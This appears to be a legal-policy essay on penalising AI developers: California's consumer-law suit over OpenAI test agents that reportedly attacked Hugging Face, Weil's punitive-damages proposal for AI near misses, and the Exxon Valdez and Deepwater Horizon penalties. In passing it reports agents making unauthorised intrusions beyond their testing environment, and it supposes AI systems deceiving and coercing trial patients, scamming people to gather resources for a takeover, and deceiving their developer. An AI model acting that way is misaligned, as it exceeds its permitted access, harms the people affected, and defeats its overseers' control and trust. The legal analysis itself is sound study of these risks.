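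If violations were counted by agent, the maximum penalty would depend on how OpenAI divided up the work. If 70 agents had done the same damage as 700, the maximum would fall by 90%. The state could instead count each unauthorised action. If every agent had committed ten intrusions, there would be 7,000 violations and a maximum of $17.5 million for each defendant. OpenAI would answer that it made one decision, to test the models in an insecure environment, and shouldn't be penalised 7,000 times for it.

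Only the misleading statements could plausibly produce a penalty in the billions. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in civil penalties for the deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial court had counted violations by the number of misleading brochures, instructions and other communications the company circulated, not by the number of injured patients. It imposed $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, so the total represents about 240,000 violations.

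The Court of Appeal also removed roughly $42 million from the original award because the state hadn't proved what the company's representatives said in some of their conversations with doctors. Bonta would similarly need evidence of what OpenAI said and how widely its statements circulated in California. He couldn't assume that every ChatGPT user in the state had read them. If 40,000 Californians had opened a misleading safety report, and the court counted each reader as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. At the Johnson & Johnson rate, the penalty would be $50 million.

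Some of the Johnson & Johnson penalties came under California's separate False Advertising Law, which also allows up to $2,500 per violation. The OpenAI caption doesn't cite that law. A court may also see OpenAI's statements as less serious than Johnson & Johnson's mesh brochures, which misinformed doctors and patients about an operation. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates experimental models.

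The UCL gives courts more guidance than SB 53 does on setting a penalty below the maximum. Its factors include how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets and net worth. Several of these would also matter to a jury awarding punitive damages, but the state can raise them without first proving malice. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also limit the penalty, and OpenAI would certainly invoke it against a penalty of $2.5 billion.

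### What this does to a developer's incentives

Even a small chance of the largest count can greatly raise the penalty a company expects to pay. Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance of a $2.5 billion penalty and a 90% chance of a $200,000 one. Its expected penalty would have been about $250 million, far more than the $5 million cost of the tests in the earlier examples, so it would have had reason to run them. A developer that read the same statute but dismissed the chance of the larger penalty would have expected to pay $200,000 and skipped the tests.

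The penalty would also depend on how many people a company misled rather than how dangerous its conduct was. Suppose one developer makes a false claim about a harmless model to 10 million customers, while another loses control of a model that can attack power grids but never told anyone its tests were safe. If a court counted only misleading communications, the first could owe up to $25 billion and the second nothing. The state could still sue the second developer over unfair practices or nuisance, but probably for far fewer violations.

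A developer can reduce its exposure by making its safety claims true or, at lower cost, by making fewer of them. SB 53 limits the second option by requiring large developers to publish safety documents. If those documents are misleading, a prosecutor may be able to seek a UCL penalty for each person who received them. The UCL could thus make up for SB 53's low penalty cap, though vague promises are harder to prove false.

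### Suits by other states

Other states have turned to consumer law too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, including risks to children. The attorney general's office called it the first such suit by a state against the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts seek damages, an injunction, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, which would be up to $10 billion for a million violations (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Because Florida is suing Altman personally, he could bear part of a penalty that would otherwise fall on the company's shareholders and customers. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT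 users, including claims that the chatbot had given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI responded to those suits in October, saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The ChatGPT suits concern injuries to the product's users, while California's suit concerns the danger that internal testing creates for people who may never have used an OpenAI product. Other states may follow California. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).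 Most of those laws presumably already cover AI, so a state without a frontier AI law can still seek civil penalties from a developer.

### Why the older statutes came first

In November 2025, Bonta joined 35 other attorneys general in asking Congress not to override state AI laws. They wrote that states must be able to use existing laws as well as devise new approaches (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). A year later, the older laws fit the Hugging Face attack better, because the UCL and nuisance law let the state challenge the testing itself and ask a court to make OpenAI change it, while section 22757.15 provides only for a penalty.

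Suing under the older statutes makes the outcome less certain than suing under SB 53. To prove a breach of SB 53, the state can compare a company's conduct with its framework. To win under the older statutes, Bonta has to persuade a court that insecure testing is unfair or a nuisance, then argue about how many violations there were. OpenAI can appeal on each point, and meanwhile other developers won't know what standard they have to meet.

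The case still shows that a state can act on a near miss. Bonta sued four months after an attack with no reported injuries, and he didn't have to wait for Hugging Face to claim damages. The UCL doesn't let him seek a penalty based on the catastrophe that might have happened, however. If the agents had nearly shut down a hospital network, the court could treat the violation as more serious, but the maximum penalty for that violation would still be $2,500.

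## A proposal for punitive damages after AI near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system hurts someone in a way that could easily have gone much worse, juries should make the developer pay punitive damages for the larger harm it risked but didn't cause. California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't allow such awards. Weil was due to present the idea again in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The awards could run to billions of dollars, but the US Supreme Court's current limits on punitive damages would probably cut them by 99% or more.

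### Charging for harm that didn't happen

Weil starts from the premise that some harms are too large for any lawsuit to compensate. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he describes catastrophes that leave nobody to sue, stop the courts from functioning, or cost more than the company and its insurers could pay. As he understands it, liability policies now cover at most around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

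His paper set the threshold much higher, at $1 trillion. In the interview, he suggests that courts start with a low figure and let a developer raise it by proving that it can buy more insurance. Compensation would then address the risk of harms below the threshold, and punitive damages the risk of harms above it.

This premise isn't very controversial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market.

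His next premise is that conduct which risks a catastrophe will sometimes cause a smaller harm instead. Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred of them fall ill. The company presumably wouldn't have deployed the system unless it thought it was safe, but the company couldn't have been confident that any failure would be this limited.

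Another of Weil's examples is a failed takeover, in which a system scams people online to gather resources before its operators shut it down. In both cases the victims can sue, and the company can still pay damages.

Weil concludes that juries should use these cases to "pull forward" the cost of the catastrophe. The developer can't pay for the catastrophe afterwards, so it should pay for having risked it when it is sued over a lesser injury. This argument depends on small and large failures having common causes. A system that deceives patients might also deceive its developer about something far more dangerous, but misreading a dosage table is probably weak evidence of extinction risk.

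### The changes Weil wants in the law

Current law would block most of this, so Weil asks for several changes.

| Change | Current law | Who could make the change, in Weil's view |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for training and deploying unpredictable, hard-to-control systems | Victims usually have to prove a lack of reasonable care | Courts or legislatures |
| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | Victims have to prove one or the other | Courts could, but legislatures are likelier to |
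| Punitive damages that include risks which never materialised | No precedent | The same |
| Compulsory insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities | No such duty | Legislatures only |
| Damages for the value of a dead person's life to that person | Not available in almost any state | State legislatures |

Weil wants strict liability because negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to build a safe system. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not releasing the system doesn't count as one. He compares this to a road accident, where a court considers whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Weil thinks they could extend it to some AI development fairly easily, although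 he doesn't expect them to by default.

Weil told AXRP that dropping the malice requirement is a "much heavier lift". He argues for it because compensation can deter too little whether or not the company was malicious. A developer that honestly underestimates a risk can leave the public with the same uninsurable danger as one that ignores it. But punitive damages also express disapproval, and punishing a careful company beyond the harm it did seems unfair to many people. Weil prefers the economic view, which focuses on deterrence, but acknowledges that it isn't dominant among lawyers. Courts never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, and he tells listeners not to expect courts to follow his advice either.

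According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, judges also couldn't confine the change to AI, so abolishing the malice rule would affect every kind of accident. A legislature could write a rule for AI alone and announce it before the first injury. Weil admits that legislatures rarely make suing easier, since most tort reform statutes limit liability. He hopes that if politicians consider banning or pausing large models, making developers pay for the risks they take will look moderate by comparison.

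The change to damages for death fills a gap in the law. When someone dies, the estate can claim for losses before the death and the family can claim for its own losses, but in almost every state nobody can claim for the loss of the life itself. If courts applied these rules literally, a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court would do this, but he worries that juries would undervalue mass death.

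### A $5 billion award for $5 million of harm

Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is:

**0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million**

The release also creates a 2% chance of a near miss that does $5 million of harm to people who can sue. If the developer is to expect to pay $100 million for the risk of catastrophe, and it will pay only after a near miss, the punitive award has to be:

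**$100 million ÷ 0.02 = $5 billion**

This calculation works like the multiplier for wrongdoers who escape liability, but it uses the chance of a near miss instead of the chance of being held liable. The award is 1,000 times the actual harm.

Weil has a more general formula for cases with several victims or several kinds of near miss. He sets it out in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024):

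**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is $100 million in the example. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.

EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this figure across all compensable harms. The ratio of EP to EA makes awards larger for injuries that are most closely linked to the catastrophic risk. If EP is 0.2 and EA is 0.4, for example, the plaintiff gets half of what the rest of the formula would give.

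The size of the award depends heavily on how a court reads CT. If CT means the harm expected at the time of release, it is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. A single plaintiff who suffered the whole $5 million loss would then receive 50 times N, the $5 billion above. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $5 million and the award $100 million. The developer would pay that only 2% of the time, so it would expect to pay $2 million for a $100 million risk.

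Weil's stated aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In this example, the $5 billion award achieves that, but the $100 million award would do so only if a near miss were almost certain.

### What *Gore* and *State Farm* would leave of it

Either award would run into the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The main case is *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). BMW's American distributor had sold Ira Gore a new car without telling him that it had been repainted at a cost of $601. An Alabama jury found that he had lost $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even the reduced award, at 500 times the harm, was "grossly excessive" and violated the company's right to due process.

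The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) came closer to a numerical limit. An insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against a customer, and the Utah courts had awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court declined to set a strict maximum for the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, but held that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would be constitutional. A ratio of 9 to 1 would reduce the award in the near-miss example from $5 billion to $45 million.

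| Size of the punitive award | Award | Multiple of the $5 million harm | What the developer expects to pay, at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expected cost of the catastrophe | $5 billion | 1,000 | $100 million |
| N paid once, after a near miss | $100 million | 20 | $2 million |
| Nine times compensation | $45 million | 9 | $900,000 |
| Equal to compensation | $5 million | 1 | $100,000 |

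Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of a near miss. A developer facing the $5 billion award would pay for it. One facing $45 million would not, because the precaution would save it only about $1 million in expected liability, including compensation.

Even $45 million may be too high, because the Court also said in *State Farm* that when compensation is substantial, a punitive award of about the same size may be the most the Constitution allows. It considered the couple's $1 million substantial and thought the facts would probably justify a punitive award near that amount. The couple had no physical injuries, so the patients in the clinical trial would have a better case for a higher multiple.

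The Court left room for larger ratios when an especially egregious act causes little economic loss, or when the harm is hard to detect or value. Some near misses would meet those conditions. But Weil wants punitive damages even when the developer's conduct wasn't egregious, which conflicts with the Court's view that reprehensibility is the most important consideration. A state legislature could abolish its own malice rule, but it couldn't stop a judge from weighing reprehensibility under the federal Constitution. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have a strong argument against any large ratio.

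The Court was also unsympathetic to the economic reasoning behind multipliers. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award partly because State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the actual harm to the couple. Justice Stephen Breyer had been more receptive in *Gore*. In a concurrence joined by two other justices, he cited Shavell's multiplier and suggested that a theory of that general kind might have kept awards from being arbitrary. Weil's formula might do the same, if juries could estimate its inputs.

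A developer could also object on geographic grounds. In *Gore*, the Court required a state's punishment to protect that state's own people and economy. If only a tenth of the $10 trillion loss would fall on the state where the plaintiff sued, the developer could argue that the expected loss was $10 million and the full award should be $500 million. The plaintiff could reply that the Court was mainly concerned about states punishing business done elsewhere, whereas a developer that trains and releases a model in California has acted in California.

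Weil's main reply on due process is that a statute would give companies fair warning. That answers part of *Gore* well, since the Court stressed that BMW couldn't have foreseen such a severe punishment. But in *State Farm* the Court also required awards to be reasonable and proportionate to the harm, so a developer with years of notice that it might owe 1,000 times the damage could still call the multiple excessive.

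These limits have always had critics. In *State Farm*, Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that the Constitution doesn't restrict the size of punitive awards, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted to leave the matter largely to the states. A later book chapter, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, is subtitled "The Misguided Legacy of Proportionality". Weil's proposal would be much easier to carry out if the Court adopted the dissenters' position, but lower courts must apply the majority's.

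### Whether potential harm counts

A plaintiff's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had used a worthless deed to claim another company's drilling rights, hoping to pay less in royalties. It caused $19,000 of actual damage, but the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. In *Gore*, the Court explained that it had compared the award with what the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked, which made the ratio no more than about 10 to 1.

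The same method could greatly change the result in the near-miss example, because the $5 billion award is 1,000 times the actual harm but only 0.05% of the $10 trillion loss the model might have caused. A court might instead multiply the potential loss by its probability, which gives $100 million. An award of nine times that amount would be $900 million. The developer would then expect to pay $18 million for a $100 million risk. That is far more than it would expect to pay under a limit tied to actual harm, but still less than a fifth of the full cost.

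*TXO* supports the proposal less than those figures suggest, because the Court referred to harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct. TXO was trying to take its victims' royalties, so it intended their loss. The AI developer was not trying to cause a catastrophe, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is hard to describe as likely.

The Court has also described the relevant potential harm as harm to the plaintiff. In *State Farm*, it barred judges from using punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical claims. Nearly all the victims of a global catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff.

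Plaintiffs could try to get around this by counting only the harm to themselves. Suppose 100 patients share the $5 million loss, and the catastrophe would have killed all of them. At $10 million per life, their potential loss was $1 billion, so a $5 billion award would be only five times as large. But if the court multiplies that loss by the 1 in 100,000 chance of the catastrophe, it falls to $10,000, and potential harm adds almost nothing to the case. The size of the award could therefore depend heavily on whether courts adjust potential harm for its probability.

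*TXO* is also a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Only three justices joined the part of the main opinion that found the award's size reasonable. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the outcome because TXO's wrongdoing was deliberate, and Scalia and Thomas agreed because they saw no constitutional limit on the amount. Courts can still consider potential harm, because a majority accepted the idea in *Gore*, but the Supreme Court has never applied it to a remote disaster that nobody intended.

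### How a $1 million ceiling could reduce a jury's award

Under *Gore*, judges also compare a punitive award with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so the penalties in frontier AI laws are directly relevant to punitive damages. Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000, and the $2 million award was 1,000 times as large. The Court thought penalties of this size gave BMW no warning that it might owe millions. In *State Farm*, the nearest civil penalty was a $10,000 fine for fraud, which the $145 million award "dwarfed".

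A developer could make the same comparison with SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A $45 million punitive award would be 45 times that cap, and a $5 billion award would be 5,000 times. The Court has told judges to give "substantial deference" to a legislature's view of the right sanction. The developer could argue that California's legislators considered catastrophic AI risk specifically and settled on $1 million for the worst violation. It could add that they dropped a higher maximum of $10 million for companies that repeatedly and knowingly created a serious danger.

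The plaintiff could answer that SB 53 penalises disclosure failures and broken promises, not injuries, so its maximum penalty is poor evidence of how severely the state wants to punish a developer that hurts people. In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought an executive could reasonably have read state laws on disclosing car repairs as safe harbours, which shield a company from liability if it complies. A developer has less room to read SB 53 that way because the statute preserves duties under other laws.

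The developer's position improves if the plaintiff relies on a promise that the developer made in its framework and then broke. If the developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run, and the missing test led to the injury, SB 53 penalises the same conduct that the plaintiff is suing over. The breach would help the plaintiff show that the developer behaved badly, but it would also invite a comparison between the punitive damages and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

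The plaintiff could then argue that each skipped check is a separate violation. If the company skipped 52 weekly checks, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $52 million, and a $45 million punitive award would no longer look excessive. This might not persuade a court, since in *Gore* the justices considered all 14 of BMW's similar sales in Alabama and still found that the state's penalties gave no fair notice of a multimillion-dollar award. The plaintiff could also cite large penalties that courts have imposed under older statutes, such as the roughly $302 million against Johnson & Johnson.

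No court appears to have ruled on how a frontier AI law's penalty ceiling affects a punitive award, so both sides' arguments are untested. The ceiling would probably matter less than the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm*, the Court discussed reprehensibility and proportion at length but spent only a few lines on civil penalties. A low ceiling is more likely to be an additional reason for a judge to reduce an award than the only reason.

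Still, a legislature that sets a low civil penalty may weaken private suits that it meant to leave alone. SB 1047 would have had the opposite effect, because its maximum for a first violation was $100 million for a model with a training compute cost of $1 billion, and a plaintiff could have cited that figure to support a large award. A state that wants a low penalty for paperwork failures could say in the statute that the amount is not a guide to punitive damages for injuries. That wouldn't bind a federal court on a constitutional question, but it would make it harder for a developer to argue that the legislature had already chosen the right amount.

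### Juries would have to guess the probabilities

Nobody can directly observe a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, and small changes in the estimate change the award by billions of dollars. The full award in the example is $50 billion if the jury believes the chance was 1 in 10,000, and $500 million if it believes the chance was 1 in a million.

Weil would have experts build the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, they would estimate the probability that the model was capable of it, and then the probability that it would take that route if it could. If those figures were 1% and 0.1%, the combined chance would be 1 in 100,000. They would multiply each route's combined chance by the loss it would cause, then add the results across routes. Weil calls the total a lower bound, because the experts would surely miss some routes.

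The jury would also have to avoid hindsight, which may be difficult for jurors who have just heard from hundreds of sick patients. Weil's post defines the expected harm as what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or release, with the information the developer had or should have had. Experts can use the near miss to decide which routes to study, but they shouldn't raise their estimates of how probable those routes were because of it.

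He told AXRP more broadly that juries don't need to be accurate in each case. If some overestimate the risk and others underestimate it by similar amounts, a developer deciding whether to release a model still faces roughly the right expected cost. A consistent bias in one direction would distort that cost.

That reply doesn't account for the limit on what a company can pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $6 billion. If every jury awarded the correct $5 billion, the developer would pay in full. If half the juries awarded $1 billion and half awarded $9 billion, the average award would still be $5 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $3.5 billion, because it couldn't pay the last $3 billion of the larger award. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence whenever the highest awards exceed what the company can pay.

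A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which the award rises with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. He would accept a legislature enacting a better formula if somebody devised one with inputs that juries could estimate.

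*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that punitive damages would make companies more careful, because the awards send developers an "oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. It prefers a government programme that would cover uninsurable losses and charge developers according to their risk, if the government could price that risk accurately. It also expects this programme to produce less litigation. But the government would have to estimate the same remote probabilities before anything had gone wrong, and Weil thinks people will understand a system's dangers better once it has failed. He similarly objects to taxing large models, since a tax based on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

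### A catastrophe may come without a near miss

The scheme raises no money from a system that behaves perfectly until it causes a disaster. Weil concedes in a later blog post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* warns that smaller harms linked to the catastrophic risk might be hard to find.

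His partial answer is that developers only have to expect near misses for punitive damages to deter them. If they believe a dangerous model would probably hurt someone on a smaller scale first, and that a huge award would follow, they have a reason to make the model safer before release. In the best case, no near miss happens and nobody pays. Compulsory insurance would help when a company's executives dismiss the danger, because they would also have to convince an insurer. But an insurer that expects no claims before a catastrophe, and can't pay for much of the catastrophe itself, has little reason to charge for the risk.

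Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. They could, for instance, train a model never to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil recognises this danger, and his formula partly guards against it. If the developer halves the chance of a near miss from 2% to 1% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the full award doubles to $10 billion, so the expected payment stays at $100 million.

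The safeguard fails once the award exceeds what the company can pay. If the chance of a near miss were 0.1%, the award would have to be $100 billion. A developer with $10 billion in assets and insurance would expect to pay only $10 million, a tenth of the risk it had created. It could eliminate almost all of its liability without reducing that risk.

The same limit applies when the risk of catastrophe is high. If the chance of the $10 trillion loss were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award after a near miss would be $500 billion. The proposal therefore works best for unlikely catastrophes that usually come with some warning, and worst for the most dangerous models.

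Punitive damages for a near miss also require a victim who can sue. Hugging Face could presumably have claimed the cost of repairing its systems after the July 2026 attack. Under Weil's rules, it could also have asked a jury to add damages for part of the risk that OpenAI's agents would attack something more critical. If the agents had done no compensable damage, that claim would probably have failed, leaving only a civil penalty.

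### Windfalls and settlements

In the worked example, people who lost $5 million would receive 1,000 times that amount on top of their compensation. Weil replies that plaintiffs need not receive all the punitive damages, because the damages are meant to deter rather than compensate. A legislature could send most of the money to the state and leave the victims enough to make suing worthwhile. The award would then work much like a civil penalty, except that an injured person would decide whether to bring the case.

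Most such cases would probably never reach a verdict. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce findings of fact or precedents. Settlements might also deter less than verdicts, even if the parties expect the jury to follow Weil's formula. People who have lost $5 million might accept $500 million rather than gamble on $5 billion, and the developer would then pay a tenth of what the formula requires. If the state were entitled to most of any punitive award, both sides would have even more reason to settle early and call the whole payment compensation.

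According to the same paper, uncertainty about tort liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. That is a serious problem for a plan that requires developers to insure. Weil would be content for a high premium to delay a dangerous model, but an insurer that can't predict what juries will do may also refuse to cover a fairly safe one.

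## Two oil spills in which both tools were used

Juries would set the awards in Weil's scheme, and juries are often criticized as unpredictable. The US Supreme Court made that criticism at length in a case about the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. After that spill, and again after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, governments sought public penalties and private plaintiffs sought punitive damages. Exxon paid $25 million in criminal fines and owed $507.5 million in punitive damages before interest, while BP agreed to a $5.5 billion civil penalty and owed no punitive damages.

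### How $5 billion became $507.5 million

The Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil (about 260,000 barrels). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, left the bridge two minutes before a difficult turn, and the officer he left in charge had no licence to navigate those waters. Witnesses said Hazelwood had drunk at least five double vodkas before sailing. Exxon knew about his earlier treatment for alcohol abuse but presented no evidence that it had monitored him afterwards.

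A jury found both the captain and the company reckless. In 1994 it awarded $5,000 in punitive damages against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon, for a class of more than 32,000 people that included fishermen, Alaska Natives and landowners. Exxon spent the next 14 years fighting the award. The Ninth Circuit's *Baker, et al v. Exxon Mobil Corp., et al* (2009), a late ruling in the case by the federal appeals court that covers Alaska, describes how the award shrank.

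| Year | Punitive damages against Exxon | Who set the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $5 billion | The jury |
| 2002 | $4 billion | The trial judge, after the appeals court ordered a reduction |
| 2004 | $4.5 billion | The trial judge, after the appeals court told him to reconsider |
| 2006 | $2.5 billion | The appeals court |
| 2008 | $507.5 million | The Supreme Court |

The same judge set punitive damages for the same spill at two amounts half a billion dollars apart. The final award was about a tenth of the jury's.

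The Ninth Circuit then added interest at 5.9% a year from September 1996. Exxon's lawyer put the interest at $480 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon must pay $480 million in interest over Valdez oil tanker spill*, so the total came to nearly $1 billion. A company that owed no interest could reduce the real cost of a judgment by appealing for years, but Exxon gained from the delay only if it could earn more than 5.9% on the money.

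### Why the Court limited the award to the size of the compensation

The U.S. Supreme Court was troubled by the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards, not by their usual size. Most studies it cited found that the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensation in the same case. In one large study of state trials, the median punitive award by a jury was 0.62 times compensation, but a few enormous awards raised the mean to 2.90 times. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 13.81. Awards by judges varied less, but their standard deviation was still 4.54.

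The Court thought a penalty should be predictable enough that even a person who cares only about the consequences can see what is at stake. It considered three ways to achieve this. It doubted that better-worded instructions would work, because loose standards had failed to make federal judges consistent in criminal sentencing. It rejected a maximum in dollars because injuries vary too much for a single figure, and because a legislature can adjust the figure for inflation and revisit it when necessary, while a court has to wait for a suitable case. The remaining option was a ratio of punitive damages to compensation.

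The Court chose a one-to-one ratio, somewhat above the median, and applied it to the trial judge's estimate of $507.5 million for the relevant compensation. It intended this ratio for cases like Exxon's, in which the defendant was reckless but not malicious, wasn't seeking profit, and caused so much damage that prosecutors and victims were bound to pursue it. Justice John Paul Stevens would have let the $2.5 billion award stand.

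The Court's point about inevitable lawsuits fits the economists' multiplier, which adds nothing to compensation when a company is sure to be liable. A one-to-one ratio makes a company pay twice the compensation, which the formula would justify only if the company had a 50% chance of escaping liability. Exxon had almost no chance of escaping it, so on deterrence grounds alone even $507.5 million in punitive damages was hard to justify, unless the compensation had left out much of the harm. But the Court also wanted punitive damages to punish, a purpose the formula doesn't account for.

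The one-to-one limit is a rule of maritime law, which federal judges largely make, and Congress could change it. It doesn't bind a state court hearing an ordinary injury claim against an AI developer. That court would apply only the looser constitutional limits and the state's own rules. The developer could still cite the Supreme Court's reasoning, particularly if its conduct was reckless but not malicious.

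Exxon also argued that the Clean Water Act, the federal statute on water pollution, ruled out punitive damages because it set its own penalties. The Court disagreed because it found no clear sign that Congress meant the Act to provide the only remedies for water pollution, and it didn't think punitive damages for private losses would interfere with the statute. A developer that claimed a state AI law had abolished punitive damages would face a similar objection, and SB 53's preservation of other legal duties would make the claim even harder to defend.

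### The fine that prosecutors mostly forgave

The governments settled with Exxon long before the jury reached its verdict. In March 1991 they announced a deal that included a $100 million criminal fine, half of which they would forgive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exxon to Pay Record One Billion Dollars in Criminal Fines* (1991). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a federal judge rejected the fine the next month.

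In September the parties agreed on a new fine of $150 million, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* forgave $125 million of it, so the amount Exxon would actually pay fell from $50 million to $25 million. Restitution doubled to $100 million, but the agreement describes this as "non-punitive". The Justice Department also gave up any further civil penalties over the spill.

Prosecutors discounted the fine by one dollar for every 20 that Exxon had voluntarily spent in response to the spill, and they put that spending at $2.5 billion, according to the federal announcement attached to the Alaska Office of the Governor's *Exxon Valdez Settlement Reached* (1991). This formula rewards a company for cleaning up, which is useful after a spill. It also means that a company rich enough to pay for a big cleanup can expect a smaller punishment for causing the spill.

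The civil settlement was much larger, at $900 million, but it paid for restoring the area and reimbursed the governments for their costs. Exxon paid in instalments until 2001. Discounted at 5.9%, the rate later used for the punitive award, those payments were worth roughly $710 million in 1991. According to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Settlement*, the governments could also ask for up to $100 million more if they discovered damage that nobody could have foreseen. In 2006 they presented a $92 million plan to clean up lingering oil. They dropped the claim in 2015 (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Won't Seek Additional $92 Million for Exxon Valdez Spill*, 2015).

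By the time the punitive award became final, Exxon had paid about $3.4 billion for the cleanup, the government cases and voluntary settlements with private parties. The $507.5 million award added about 15% to that and was 20 times the criminal fine Exxon paid. Most of the punishment in this case came from the jury, even after the courts cut its award by 90%.

### A civil penalty for each barrel

Congress answered the Exxon Valdez spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly raised the civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded 20 years later, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for nearly three months, the government could use a formula that rises with the size of a spill:

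**maximum penalty = barrels of oil discharged × dollars per barrel**

In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana applied this formula to BP. The owner or operator of the source of a spill is liable for a penalty even without fault, so the court also held Anadarko, a co-owner of the well, liable. The penalty rate is higher if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

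The judge had already found both. A pressure test shortly before the explosion had failed to show that the cement was keeping oil and gas out of the well. BP's manager on the rig accepted the result as a pass, and a senior BP engineer who questioned it didn't insist on another test. The judge considered this an extreme departure from proper care, because repeating the test would have been a small burden compared with the possible disaster.

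The rate usually cited for gross negligence at the time of the spill is $4,300 a barrel. At that rate, the court's estimate of 3.19 million barrels puts the maximum penalty at about $13.7 billion. Yates's *BP appeals ‘grossly negligent’ finding in Deepwater Horizon disaster* reported that the government was seeking $12 billion in June 2015, which works out to about $3,760 a barrel.

At the same rate, the maximum penalty for the 260,000 barrels spilled by the Exxon Valdez would have been about $1.1 billion. Exxon's fine was $25 million.

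### Counting barrels without a meter

Applying the formula requires a count of the barrels, but the well had, in the judge's words, "no meter". The parties argued over the volume of oil in a trial from 7 to 18 October 2013. Experts' estimates of the amount that left the reservoir ranged from 2.4 million to 6 million barrels.

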